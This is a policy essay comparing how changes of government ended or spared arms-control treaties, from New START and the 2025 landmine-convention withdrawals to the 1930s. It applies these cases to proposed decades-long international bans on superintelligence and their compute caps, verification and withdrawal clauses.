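A change of government had already saved New START once. Trump's first administration would not extend the treaty without wider limits on Russian warheads, and it had 16 days left when Joe Biden took office on January 20, 2021. Biden and Putin then extended it for the full five years it allowed. Any account of how new governments endanger treaties has to include this case as well as the withdrawals.

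The extension also made February 5, 2026, the treaty's final expiry date, because the parties could not lawfully extend it again. Keeping any limits after that would have taken a new agreement or a voluntary promise. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, reports that Washington was not interested because it did not want to restrict its arsenal while China was enlarging its own. Days before the expiry, Trump said, "We'll just do a better agreement" (Averre, 2026, *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*).

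It is unclear what replaced the treaty. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, the podcast hosts Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a report that Trump's envoys had made a handshake deal with Russia to stay within the limits for six months while talks began. Lewis pointed out that without inspections or agreed definitions, Russia could do more or less what it liked under such a deal, and he suspected the United States could too. According to Kommersant, the two countries no longer have even tacit understandings. A few Cold War agreements on avoiding accidental war survive, but they do not limit anyone's arsenal.

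In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks on a successor should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable and did not mention treaty negotiations (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with it. The next day his deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told Interfax that there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks with the United States soon, with or without China.

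The main obstacle to a three-way treaty is the difference in arsenal size. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Trump wants a deal that includes China, but China sees no reason to accept limits from countries so far ahead of it. After the summit, Trump also cast doubt on whether the United States would reduce its own arsenal, according to Abdalla's *Trump invokes Yalta talks as he outlines vision* (2026).

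New START would have expired even if Kamala Harris had won the 2024 election, so a crude count would be wrong to attribute its end to the White House changing parties about a year earlier. Harris could not have extended the treaty, and she would have had little chance of negotiating a new one during the war in Ukraine. But the election may have kept the two countries from observing the limits for another year. Biden's officials had said in 2023 that they would keep to the limits as long as Russia did, and Harris might well have accepted Putin's offer of an extra year.

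### Five neighbours of Russia leave the landmine convention

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, bans its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland were the first members to leave, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid mines throughout its war in Ukraine.

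On March 18, 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended withdrawing from the landmine ban treaty, according to Liang (2025) in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*. They said the threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Finland announced two weeks later that it also intended to withdraw. The Baltic states had left by December, according to Abramson (2026) in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Finland left in January 2026 and Poland on February 20.

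These exits at first look like the work of new governments, since all five leaders had been in office for less than two years when their governments decided to leave. Elections in 2023 and 2024 had brought different parties to power in Finland, Poland and Lithuania, while Estonia and Latvia had each replaced a prime minister with another from the same party.

The votes in parliament tell a different story:

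- Latvia's parliament voted first, on April 16, 2025. The chair of its foreign affairs committee, Ināra Mūrniece, belonged to an opposition party, yet she defended the decision as giving the army "room for manoeuvre", according to Reuters' *Latvia's parliament agrees to exit landmines treaty amid potential Russia threat* (2025).
- In Lithuania 107 members voted to leave and none voted against. BNS (2025), a Baltic news agency, reported that two of the three who abstained came from Nemunas Dawn, a party in the new governing coalition, and that its leader did not vote. The newcomers to power were among the least keen to leave.
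- Estonia's motion won 81 of the 101 seats, according to Sytas (2025), in *Estonian parliament votes to withdraw from landmines treaty*.
- Finland's passed by 157 to 18, as Euronews reported. The governing parties held little more than half of the 200 seats, so dozens of opposition members must have voted for it.
- Poland's lower house voted 413 to 15, according to TASS's *Poland's parliament votes for withdrawing from anti-personnel mine ban convention*. President Andrzej Duda, who came from the party that Prime Minister Donald Tusk had defeated in 2023, signed the law that July, as Lidovky.cz's *Východní hranici zaminujeme do 48 hodin, hlásí Polsko. Odstoupilo od Ottawské úmluvy* recounts.

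With margins like these, the losing side at each election would almost certainly have left too. The war explains the withdrawals much better than the changes of government do. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2025) dates the rethinking to Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, but a decision took another three years. The ministers' statement came two months after Trump returned to the White House, and doubts about American protection may have hurried them, though they did not say so.

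Ukraine makes a good control case because it faced a more severe form of the same threat and made much the same choice without a new president. Volodymyr Zelensky had been president for six years when Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines. Under the convention, a country at war cannot complete a withdrawal, and the campaigners who monitor the convention consider the suspension unlawful.

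Poland and Finland are rearming with antipersonnel mines, which they had given up. Poland destroyed its last stockpile in 2016, according to The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines*, and now plans to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers. Finland intends to start making a million in 2028. Its Ministry for Foreign Affairs says in *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025) that the country still supports the convention's humanitarian goals. The convention has held up reasonably well, with three new members and 162 in all, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

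### Germany in 1933 and Japan in 1934

The strongest examples of new rulers breaking restraints come from the 1930s. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, military aircraft or submarines. A Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in 1932 to negotiate limits for other countries. Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and was a dictator within weeks. On October 14 of that year, Germany walked out of the conference and announced that it was leaving the League of Nations. In March 1935, Hitler openly rejected the Versailles limits and brought back conscription.

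Germany had been unhappy with these restraints long before Hitler. Its army secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union during the 1920s. In 1932 Franz von Papen's government stayed away from the conference for months, and Germany returned only after the other powers conceded in December that it was entitled to equal rights. Any German government in 1933 would have demanded more weapons. A democratic one might have accepted the compromise proposed that autumn, which would have made Germany wait about four years for the arms that Versailles denied it. Hitler wanted to rearm quickly and did not want a compromise. Germany's grievance and the change of regime both contributed, but the change of regime probably decided the outcome.

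The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five it allowed Britain or the United States. It was to run until the end of 1936 and continue after that unless a member gave two years' notice, which Japan did on December 29, 1934. Finke finds that none of eight comparable agreements, including this one, names particular criteria for ending the agreement entirely. The Washington treaty did have a procedure for doing so, though, because one member's notice ended it for all five.

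Japan kept its constitution and emperor, so "regime change" overstates what happened. But naval officers had assassinated Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi in May 1932, and after that the political parties no longer led governments. Within the navy, opponents of the treaties forced out many of the admirals who had supported them. Okada Keisuke, the prime minister when Japan gave notice, had been in office for under six months and was an admiral who had helped win acceptance of another naval treaty in 1930. His views made no difference, because the officers he depended on wanted to withdraw. This fits the research on alliances, which found that autocracies break commitments when a new leader relies on different supporters.

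### Treaties nobody has left

No country has ever withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention or the Antarctic Treaty, and their members have changed governments hundreds of times.

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has almost 190 members, who promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has the same supreme-interests clause and three months' notice as the NPT, so leaving would be easy. In July 2001, five months before it gave notice that it would leave the ABM Treaty, George W. Bush's administration rejected a plan to add inspections to the convention, but it kept the United States in the convention.

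No country has left the convention, but not all have complied with it. The Soviet Union was one of its three depositaries, and around the time it signed, it set up a huge secret programme to make biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The convention had no inspectors, so Soviet leaders could break it without facing the consequences of leaving. In this case the change of regime improved matters, at least for a time, though the United States still accuses Russia of running an offensive programme.

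The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military activity and nuclear explosions on the continent and sets aside its members' claims to territory there. Voting members may inspect one another's stations at any time. Withdrawal takes several years and begins with a review conference, which any voting member has been able to call since 1991. If a change approved there has not taken effect within two years, a member may give notice and leave two years after that. No member has called a conference. Argentina and Chile, which both claim territory on the continent, stayed in the treaty through military coups. Argentina and Britain, whose claims overlap, fought a war in 1982 over islands north of the treaty area, and both remained members.

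South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them all. It had six when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. He ordered their dismantling, and the country joined the NPT in 1991. One suspected motive was to keep the bombs out of the hands of the African National Congress, which took power under Nelson Mandela in 1994. But the ANC had campaigned against the bomb for years, and Mandela's government helped persuade other countries to make the NPT permanent in 1995. South Africa still holds weapons-grade uranium, under international inspection, so it could have resumed building bombs more easily than most members.

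Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine were left with Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory and promised in 1992 to give them up and join the NPT. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, lost an election in July 1994, and the country joined that December under his successor, Leonid Kuchma. Ukraine has since elected four more presidents and been invaded twice by Russia, and it is still a member of the treaty.

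### What the survivors share

Sorting the cases by date, with the year of the decision in brackets, gives this comparison:

| | Restraint ended | Restraint survived |
|---|---|---|
| New leader within the previous two years | ABM Treaty (United States, 2001); INF Treaty and Iran deal (United States, 2018); Disarmament Conference (Germany, 1933); Washington Naval Treaty (Japan, 1934); landmine convention (five states, 2025); New START (expired 2026) | New START (extended 2021); NPT (Iran, 1979; South Africa and Ukraine, 1994); Biological Weapons Convention and Antarctic Treaty (every change of leader so far) |
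| Same leader for longer | Open Skies (United States, 2020); NPT (North Korea, 2003); conventional forces treaty (Russia, 2007 and 2023); New START (suspended by Russia, 2023); test ban ratification (Russia, 2023); landmine convention (Ukraine's claimed suspension, 2025) | NPT and Biological Weapons Convention (Russia under Putin) |

The timing of an exit is a poor guide to its cause. The landmine exits are in the top row, even though the new governments made almost no difference to them. Open Skies is in the bottom row because Trump was in his fourth year, even though Hillary Clinton would almost certainly have stayed in the treaty. A four-year cut-off would move Open Skies to the top row and change nothing else.

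The treaties that survived a change of government have few terms in common. The Biological Weapons Convention is easy to leave and has no inspections, while the Antarctic Treaty is hard to leave and has some of the most generous inspection rights in any treaty. A large membership does not guarantee that countries will stay either, since the landmine convention had more than 160 members when five of them left.

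Few governments seem to have badly wanted what the surviving restraints forbade. Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, because his advisers thought they had little military use for a country with nuclear weapons. When the Soviet Union cheated on the convention, the United States had no wish to match it. A base in Antarctica would not have given any country enough military advantage to justify a quarrel with the other members of the Antarctic Treaty, and the African National Congress had no use for South Africa's nuclear bombs. By contrast, the INF Treaty banned missiles that American planners wanted in Asia.

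This explanation would be circular if the only evidence that a weapon had little value were that nobody left the treaty. Nixon's decision and the African National Congress's campaign are better evidence because both came before the restraints were tested. The Soviet Union is the exception, since it wanted biological weapons very much and stayed in the treaty because it could have them anyway. Ukraine is harder to explain because nuclear weapons might have deterred Russia. But building them would have taken years and could have lost Ukraine the Western support its defence depends on, whereas Poland and Finland could return to landmines within a few years and keep all their allies.

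A weapon's value can also change. In 2024 the landmine convention had been in force for 25 years and no country had yet left it, so it would have belonged in the list of survivors. Poland had scrapped its mines because it did not expect to need them.

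## How far does this evidence carry over to a ban on advanced AI lasting decades?

Under proposals to ban superintelligence, governments would have to maintain the ban for about as long as the landmine convention kept all its members, and give up a technology that many of them already want. The five exits offer only an analogy, which is closer on some points than on others.

### What the proposals would prohibit, and for how long

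The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, expects superintelligence built with present methods to lead to human extinction. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, proposed a shorter draft built around a compute cap, a legal limit on the computing power used to train an AI system. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for at least 20 years. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), calls on governments to "close the gates" to both superintelligence and artificial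 general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds top human ability across a broad range of tasks and acts on its own.

Three of the proposals set their limits in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer carries out.

| Proposal | What it would ban | What it would leave legal | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training with more than 10²⁴ operations; research that leads towards superintelligence | Existing models, narrow uses such as self-driving cars, and smaller training runs, with monitoring above 10²² | No end date; "potentially decades" |
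| Miotti | Developing, possessing or using systems above 10²⁴ operations; AGI and superintelligence of any size | Smaller systems, with regulation above 10²¹ | No end date; an international agency could lift the cap on compelling evidence of safety |
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence and other AI that people cannot control | AI under human control | At least 20 years |
| Aguirre | More than 10²⁷ operations in total, or 10²⁰ a second; AGI and superintelligence | "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of high autonomy, generality and intelligence | No end date; a later, deliberate choice to go further stays possible |

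The caps differ by a factor of a thousand, and the lower ones would restrict AI companies immediately. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft cites an estimate that companies had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, starting with GPT-4. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using such models, but Miotti's text forbids possessing them, so a government that joined would have to take popular products away from users.

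None of the four is strictly permanent. Even Aguirre, who argues hardest against building a successor to humanity, allows that people may later choose to create controllable AGI, once they understand the science and have discussed it worldwide. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the ban after researchers in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, have a years-long record of solving problems. Whether such conditions have been met is a matter of judgement, and a new government could appoint people who decide that they have. Under the MIRI draft that would not be enough, because the United States and China would both have to agree to the change.

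The MIRI researchers argue for a ban lasting decades because, they say, nobody knows how hard alignment is. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that leaders who had prepared for a long halt could still end it early. Some AI companies hope that AI systems will do most of the alignment research, in which case a short pause might be enough. The MIRI researchers call relying on that an irresponsible gamble. The answer to this technical question largely determines how much changes of government matter, because a pause of two or three years could begin and end under one president.

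### Five elections or eight

A 20-year ban would span five American presidential elections, and a 30-year ban seven or eight. If the United States signed in mid-2027, a 20-year ban would have to last through every election from 2028 to 2044, and a 30-year ban through every election to 2056. Even if each new president won a second term, three new presidents would take office within 20 years and four within 30. Every change of president from 1993 onwards has also changed the party in the White House, so opponents of the party that signed would probably take over responsibility for the ban fairly soon.

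The five agreements give a rough sense of how hard it would be to keep a ban on advanced AI in place for decades. Each count of years runs from the year of agreement to the decision to leave.

| Agreement | Presidential elections it passed through | Changes of leader it survived | Who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 8 | 5 | The winner of the eighth election |
| INF Treaty | 8 | 4 | The winner of the eighth election |
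| Open Skies Treaty | 7 | 3 | The winner of the seventh election |
| Iran nuclear deal | 1 | 0 | The winner of the first election |
| NPT (North Korea's membership) | Not applicable | 0 | The first new leader, after more than eight years in power |

All three of the American treaties were still in force 20 years after signature, and none reached 32. A 20-year ban would therefore have to last as long as all three did, while a 30-year ban would have to match the longest-lived. But these are agreements that failed, and the United States has stayed in the NPT since 1970, through every change of president since Nixon.

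A long ban would also have to survive changes of leadership in China, not just American elections. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012 and is 73, so a 20-year ban would almost certainly pass to a successor. The research on alliances suggests that the danger would come from a successor who depended on different supporters, and outsiders would have trouble telling in advance whether he did.

### Who would have to stay

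A ban on superintelligence would depend on two governments in particular, as the ABM and INF treaties did, but it would also have to hold almost everywhere else, as the NPT must.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The ban would collapse if either country left, so it would be about as vulnerable to a change of government in the United States as the ABM and INF treaties were, and far more vulnerable than the NPT.

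The MIRI researchers think the two countries could together bring in nearly all others through their influence, benefits such as access to AI infrastructure, and sanctions if necessary. If the researchers are right, elections in most of the world would matter little to the ban. A new government in France, for example, might want to leave, but the two powers would be determined to stop it from building advanced AI.

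AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that private companies develop most of it, while governments own the weapons, as Scher, the draft's first-named author, pointed out in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025). Those companies would have a strong interest in ending a ban, and they could back candidates who promised to do it. Missile-defence supporters in Congress played a similar part before the United States left the ABM Treaty, but unlike the opponents of an AI ban, they did not include several of the country's largest businesses. A president elected with the AI industry's support would have the ban's best-funded opponents in their own coalition.

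### A ban on something nobody has built

Superintelligence does not yet exist, so a government that agreed to a ban would not have to give up a weapon already in service. That should make a ban easier to sign, and easier to keep at first, than the INF Treaty, whose parties had to destroy missiles they already knew how to make. The ABM Treaty is a better comparison, because it faced no real test until a limited missile defence looked feasible.

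An AI ban could reach that point much sooner. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls threefold each year as researchers find better methods. At that pace, the same ability would take about one sixty-thousandth of the computing power after ten years. A cap that blocked dangerous systems in 2027 would then block very little unless governments had kept lowering it.

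Miotti proposes a conference at least once a year to revise the cap. The MIRI researchers want to slow the trend by restricting research, because otherwise ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. Aguirre accepts that caps will become harder to maintain and may become irrelevant, but argues that they would still provide valuable time.

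A new president would therefore inherit either a limit that tightened every year or a prohibition on a branch of science. Both would put more pressure on that president than on the one who signed the ban. In this respect, a ban in its early years would be less exposed to withdrawal than the nuclear agreements were, but later it would be more exposed.

A future administration could also weaken a ban by reinterpreting "superintelligence" without giving notice of withdrawal, much as Reagan's lawyers reinterpreted the ABM Treaty. Aguirre concedes that no existing definition of AGI would settle for everyone whether or when it exists. Numerical caps are harder to reinterpret, which is one reason all the detailed drafts rely on them.

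### What abstaining would cost

Unlike most of the restraints that outlasted changes of government, a ban on advanced AI would forbid something that many governments badly want. A country can have nuclear power stations without nuclear bombs, but Scher notes that a more powerful AI system is both more useful and more dangerous. He also compares AI with chlorofluorocarbons, the ozone-destroying chemicals that governments phased out under the 1987 Montreal Protocol. The market for them was worth around 10 billion dollars. Scher estimates, with wide uncertainty, that the AI industry is something like thirty times larger, which would make giving up advanced AI a much greater sacrifice.

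He and his colleagues acknowledge that their draft would mean forgoing beneficial uses of AI, giving up the American lead and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. Voters and investors would notice these losses every year, whereas hardly any American in 1985 felt poorer for lack of a missile defence. Ending the ban would be an obvious promise for an opposition candidate to make.

Aguirre replies that people would lose "surprisingly little", since some of the most useful systems are narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power that went into GPT-4. He admits that some cures would take longer to find and calls this a real loss. But he thinks waiting is better, since almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits of AGI later, while a mistake could not be undone. On national security, he says the United States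 and China are racing to determine which nation superintelligence "gets first", and he would instead spend the money on a public programme for secure and controllable AI.

Scher goes further in his reply. He argues that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over rivals, but a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its makers too. If every government believed this, no new president would have a reason to leave the ban, so the number of elections would hardly matter. Aguirre's example of such restraint is that armies have chosen not to breed cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, though they probably could. But he adds that the record of stopping major powers from developing a technology they strongly want "isn't great".

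So how much a new leader would expect to gain by leaving depends on whether they believe the danger is real. A president convinced of it would see almost nothing to gain, while an unconvinced one would see a predecessor's needless ban on the most valuable technology in the world. The evidence does not rule out either view. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Countries negotiated the NPT after seeing what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima. A ban on superintelligence that worked would prevent any comparable demonstration, and after 15 years without a disaster its critics could say that the danger had never been real.

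The proposals cover how leaders might come to believe in the danger more fully than how their successors would keep believing in it. MIRI points out that states often lack the political will for a policy and then suddenly gain it, perhaps after a crisis. But political will gained in one election cycle can be lost in another. Of the features compared here, the benefits a country forgoes by not building advanced AI probably do the most to make a ban vulnerable to a change of government.

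### How visible cheating would be

A president who wants to leave an agreement can do so more easily if a rival is cheating or may be cheating. Even under the INF Treaty, the United States suspected Russia of cheating for years before accusing it publicly.

Training the largest AI models is hard to hide. Scher says an H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, draws about as much power as a home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a medium-sized or large town. He speculatively estimates that only about three factories make the central component of all such chips. The MIRI draft would move every cluster of more than 16 of these chips (about half a million dollars' worth) into monitored sites and allow up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country.

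Scher is much less sure about smaller clusters and about the research ban, which he calls "one of our big question marks". He is reassured by the small number of leading researchers, perhaps one or two thousand technical staff at the top companies. Inspectors could interview them, and whistleblowers could report on them. He says these checks would stop working once AI systems did most of the research, because there would be no staff to interview.

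In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (2026), the security researcher Muhammad Amir argues that an AI pause fails as soon as one side suspects the other of defecting, and that "you cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor". His main evidence is that China did not stop when the United States restricted its access to advanced chips. Within a year the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making chips for Huawei that the controls were meant to block. But the United States imposed those controls to hold China back, so China's success in getting around them is little evidence of how it would treat a limit it had accepted for its own safety. It does suggest that over 20 or 30 years China could build a chip industry that doesn't depend on the few foreign companies the proposals would rely on for most of their monitoring.

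The MIRI researchers foresee that this could tempt leaders, who may one day have to weigh the risk that a rival is secretly building superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. The researchers propose that the United States and China each run their own verification, with full access to everything the inspectors collect, so that neither has to trust the other or the international staff.

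That would help a government that wanted to stay. It would do less to restrain one that wanted to leave, because outsiders could not see secret research or prove that none was happening. Large training runs would be roughly as visible as plutonium production, but research would be easier to hide, more like the Soviet biological weapons programme. Overall, a new government would find it easier to allege cheating under an AI ban than under the INF Treaty, but harder to prove it.

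### How fast a country could break out

After the United States left the ABM Treaty, other governments had years to respond before it fielded interceptors in Alaska, and after North Korea left the NPT, they had years before it tested a bomb.

Nobody knows how long a country would need to build superintelligence after leaving a ban, but it would already have chips, data centres and engineers. Scher and colleagues consider the objection that this would leave other countries too little time to intervene. They write that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments scrapped existing chips and the factories that make them, but they decided against this so that people could keep using today's AI. Their proposal relies instead on monitoring and the threat of enforcement, including military strikes on data centres as a last resort. It would also require a state that withdraws to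 give up its chips.

A short interval would make an exit more attractive, because a president could expect results before the next election. It would also make each country more nervous about the other's politics. When Bush campaigned on leaving the ABM Treaty, Russia could safely wait and see. If a leading candidate promised in 2036 to leave an AI ban, China might feel it had to act before the inauguration, and the ban could begin to fail before any change of government.

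### After one exit

An AI ban would be much harder to rejoin than the Paris Agreement, and probably harder to restore than the INF Treaty.

Suppose a president withdrew from the ban and a successor rejoined it after one four-year term. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability had fallen by a factor of three each year, it would be about one eightieth of what it had been, and the old cap would no longer serve its purpose. There would also be more chips in more places, and companies would have trained models that anyone with a copy could run. The MIRI researchers warn that once dangerous models exist, governments have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which is far more intrusive. Aguirre adds that companies come under enormous pressure to use a system they have paid for, and thieves are tempted to steal it. The successor would therefore need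 a stricter ban than the original.

After withdrawals from nuclear treaties, governments lived with the consequences and went on negotiating. They could not do so if leaving an AI ban led to a superintelligence that killed everyone, as these authors fear.

All of this makes a new government's departure more harmful, though not more likely, which is a reason to worry about even a small chance of one. But the proposals are meant to allow time for research, and a ban that collapsed after the seventh election would still have provided about 28 years. The ABM Treaty would look like a success by that standard.

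### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China, the two governments that a ban would need, are talking about AI but not about limiting it. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks, which the American side named the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After the two leaders met again on November 19, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the countries had since agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other about serious AI incidents, but that its scope and operation remained unclear.

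MIRI's proposed path to its agreement starts in much the same way. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI against targets such as power grids, then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits that each could verify. The dialogue and the proposed notification mechanism would be among the opening steps.

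On November 16, however, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Trump administration announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. China threatened countermeasures. In its account of the meeting, China called for cooperation on AI safety and for keeping the technology under human control, but did not mention the chips.

Trump has also rejected the idea of regulating AI more firmly. In September he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*. In Shenzhen he told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The second remark was about the whole relationship, not AI, but both make restraint depend on who is in office, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

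Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that the two countries must keep their relations from being "held hostage by domestic politics". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that frequent summits were valuable only if they built institutions that could settle disputes without the presidents.

A notification channel might well outlast both men, as some Cold War agreements on avoiding accidental war outlasted the people who made them, because it requires very little of each side and helps both in a crisis. Amir would build on such measures, including a rule that a human must authorize any use of lethal force, since each government benefits from them whatever its rival does. That is good advice for making an agreement last through changes of government. But he acknowledges that such rules would not stop the race, and a ban is meant to stop it.

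## What do the draft AI treaties say about leaving, and would their terms have held?

Because a ban on advanced AI would place heavy demands on its members, its drafters have to decide how a government may leave. Scher and colleagues want leaving to be slow and to carry serious consequences. Finke, who assumes that little besides reputation would hold the great powers to a ban, would let a member leave after four months. Finke's agreement would also end after five years unless its members agree on how to continue it.

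### Leaving under the MIRI draft

Article XV of the MIRI draft begins with the familiar terms that the agreement has no end date and that a member may leave under a supreme-interests clause after twelve months' notice. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice and the NPT requires three, while the Outer Space Treaty also requires a year.

Article XV requires only notice to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate. A president could therefore leave without giving the written explanation that was the main constraint in the older withdrawal clauses.

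A withdrawing state has unusual obligations during the twelve months. It must help inspectors certify that, once out, it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI. It must also either permanently disable every cluster of more than 16 top-end chips and its equipment for making advanced chips, or transfer them to control that the agreement's Executive Council approves. Even then, it can face "Protective Actions" under Article XII. Members can take these against anyone who is building superintelligence or about to, using measures that range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes. They are supposed to try sanctions and other pressure first, except in emergencies.

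Scher and colleagues want these barriers because one country leaving to race might lead others to follow, and because sanctions did not stop North Korea from building bombs after it left the NPT. They acknowledge that the surrender rules go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. Two earlier treaties are partial precedents because their obligations can outlast a notice period, though neither makes a departing state hand over equipment. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a member leaves, and Finke notes that a country at war cannot leave the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons until the war ends.

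A second version of the draft is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its exit clause, *Article XV*, is almost identical, except that the chips would be placed under control approved by a new International Superintelligence Agency. The versions differ more in who would judge a dispute over an exit. The website's full text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gives the agency a 15-member Executive Council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Each has one vote, and most decisions need only a majority. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council begins with only the United States and China, and it can act only if both agree.

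Under the website's version, the agency must also weigh the risk that a member will withdraw when that member wants to buy chip-making equipment. If a leading candidate in a member country promised to leave the treaty, the agency could delay machines for that country's factories during the campaign. Chip makers would then have a reason to prefer candidates who would stay, but voters might well see the delay as foreign interference.

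### Finke's five years and four months

Under Finke's proposal, a new organization would spend the first five years writing the conditions for raising the cap on computing power. These conditions would have to address AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members accepted them, the agreement would move to a second phase, and the cap would rise as the conditions were met. If not, the members could agree to a two-year extension or let the agreement end. Meanwhile, any member could leave on four months' notice by citing extraordinary events.

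Finke recommends a four-month notice period, based on the time it takes to build a data centre. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that was far behind but has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a facility for them. The members need to be free of the cap before that country can use its chips. Finke assumes that such a run needs roughly one large American data centre. The shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale centre is 12 months, but builders have finished one frontier facility in about four. Finke warns that construction times could shrink.

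That is fairly short by past standards. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) examined in *Exit, No Exit* have a notice period at least as long. Yet under the MIRI draft's lower cap of 10²⁴ operations, Finke's reasoning would justify hardly any notice. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about a week for 10²² operations. A thousand of them would therefore reach the cap in under two weeks, using about a thousandth of a gigawatt. The two proposals differ partly because Finke's notice period protects a member that has to leave in a hurry, while the MIRI draft's protects the members that stay.

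Finke would include no exit clause if no outsider could realistically catch up, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. The naval treaty is a better precedent for a fixed first term than for having no exit, since Japan gave notice and the treaty ended as soon as that term was over. Finke adds that several members had already violated the treaty by then, at least in spirit.

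Finke's appendix on earlier treaties wrongly gives the NPT's notice period as six months instead of three. It also has Japan leaving the naval treaty after 24 years, though the same paragraph gives the minimum term as about 14. The four-month notice period doesn't depend on either mistake. Correcting the NPT figure makes four months look less unusual for arms control, since the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and New START all set three.

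### Why drafters cannot simply make leaving hard

Each government would like an easy exit for itself and a hard one for everyone else, but the same clause applies to all of them. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020) describe both sides of this in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*. An exit clause gives a state insurance by letting it leave if other members do or if circumstances change, and a long notice period protects it against another member's sudden exit. They also report that Koremenos and Nau found longer notice periods in agreements whose members had more reason to defect.

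Peacock and colleagues then tested whether such clauses attract members, using 619 environmental agreements and mainly signatures from 2004 to 2014. States were more likely to sign agreements with longer notice periods, though few agreements had them. States also preferred the kinds of withdrawal clause they had signed before. On this evidence, twelve months' notice need not deter states from joining an AI ban. But environmental agreements don't make departing members give up valuable equipment, so the study doesn't show whether the surrender rule would deter states.

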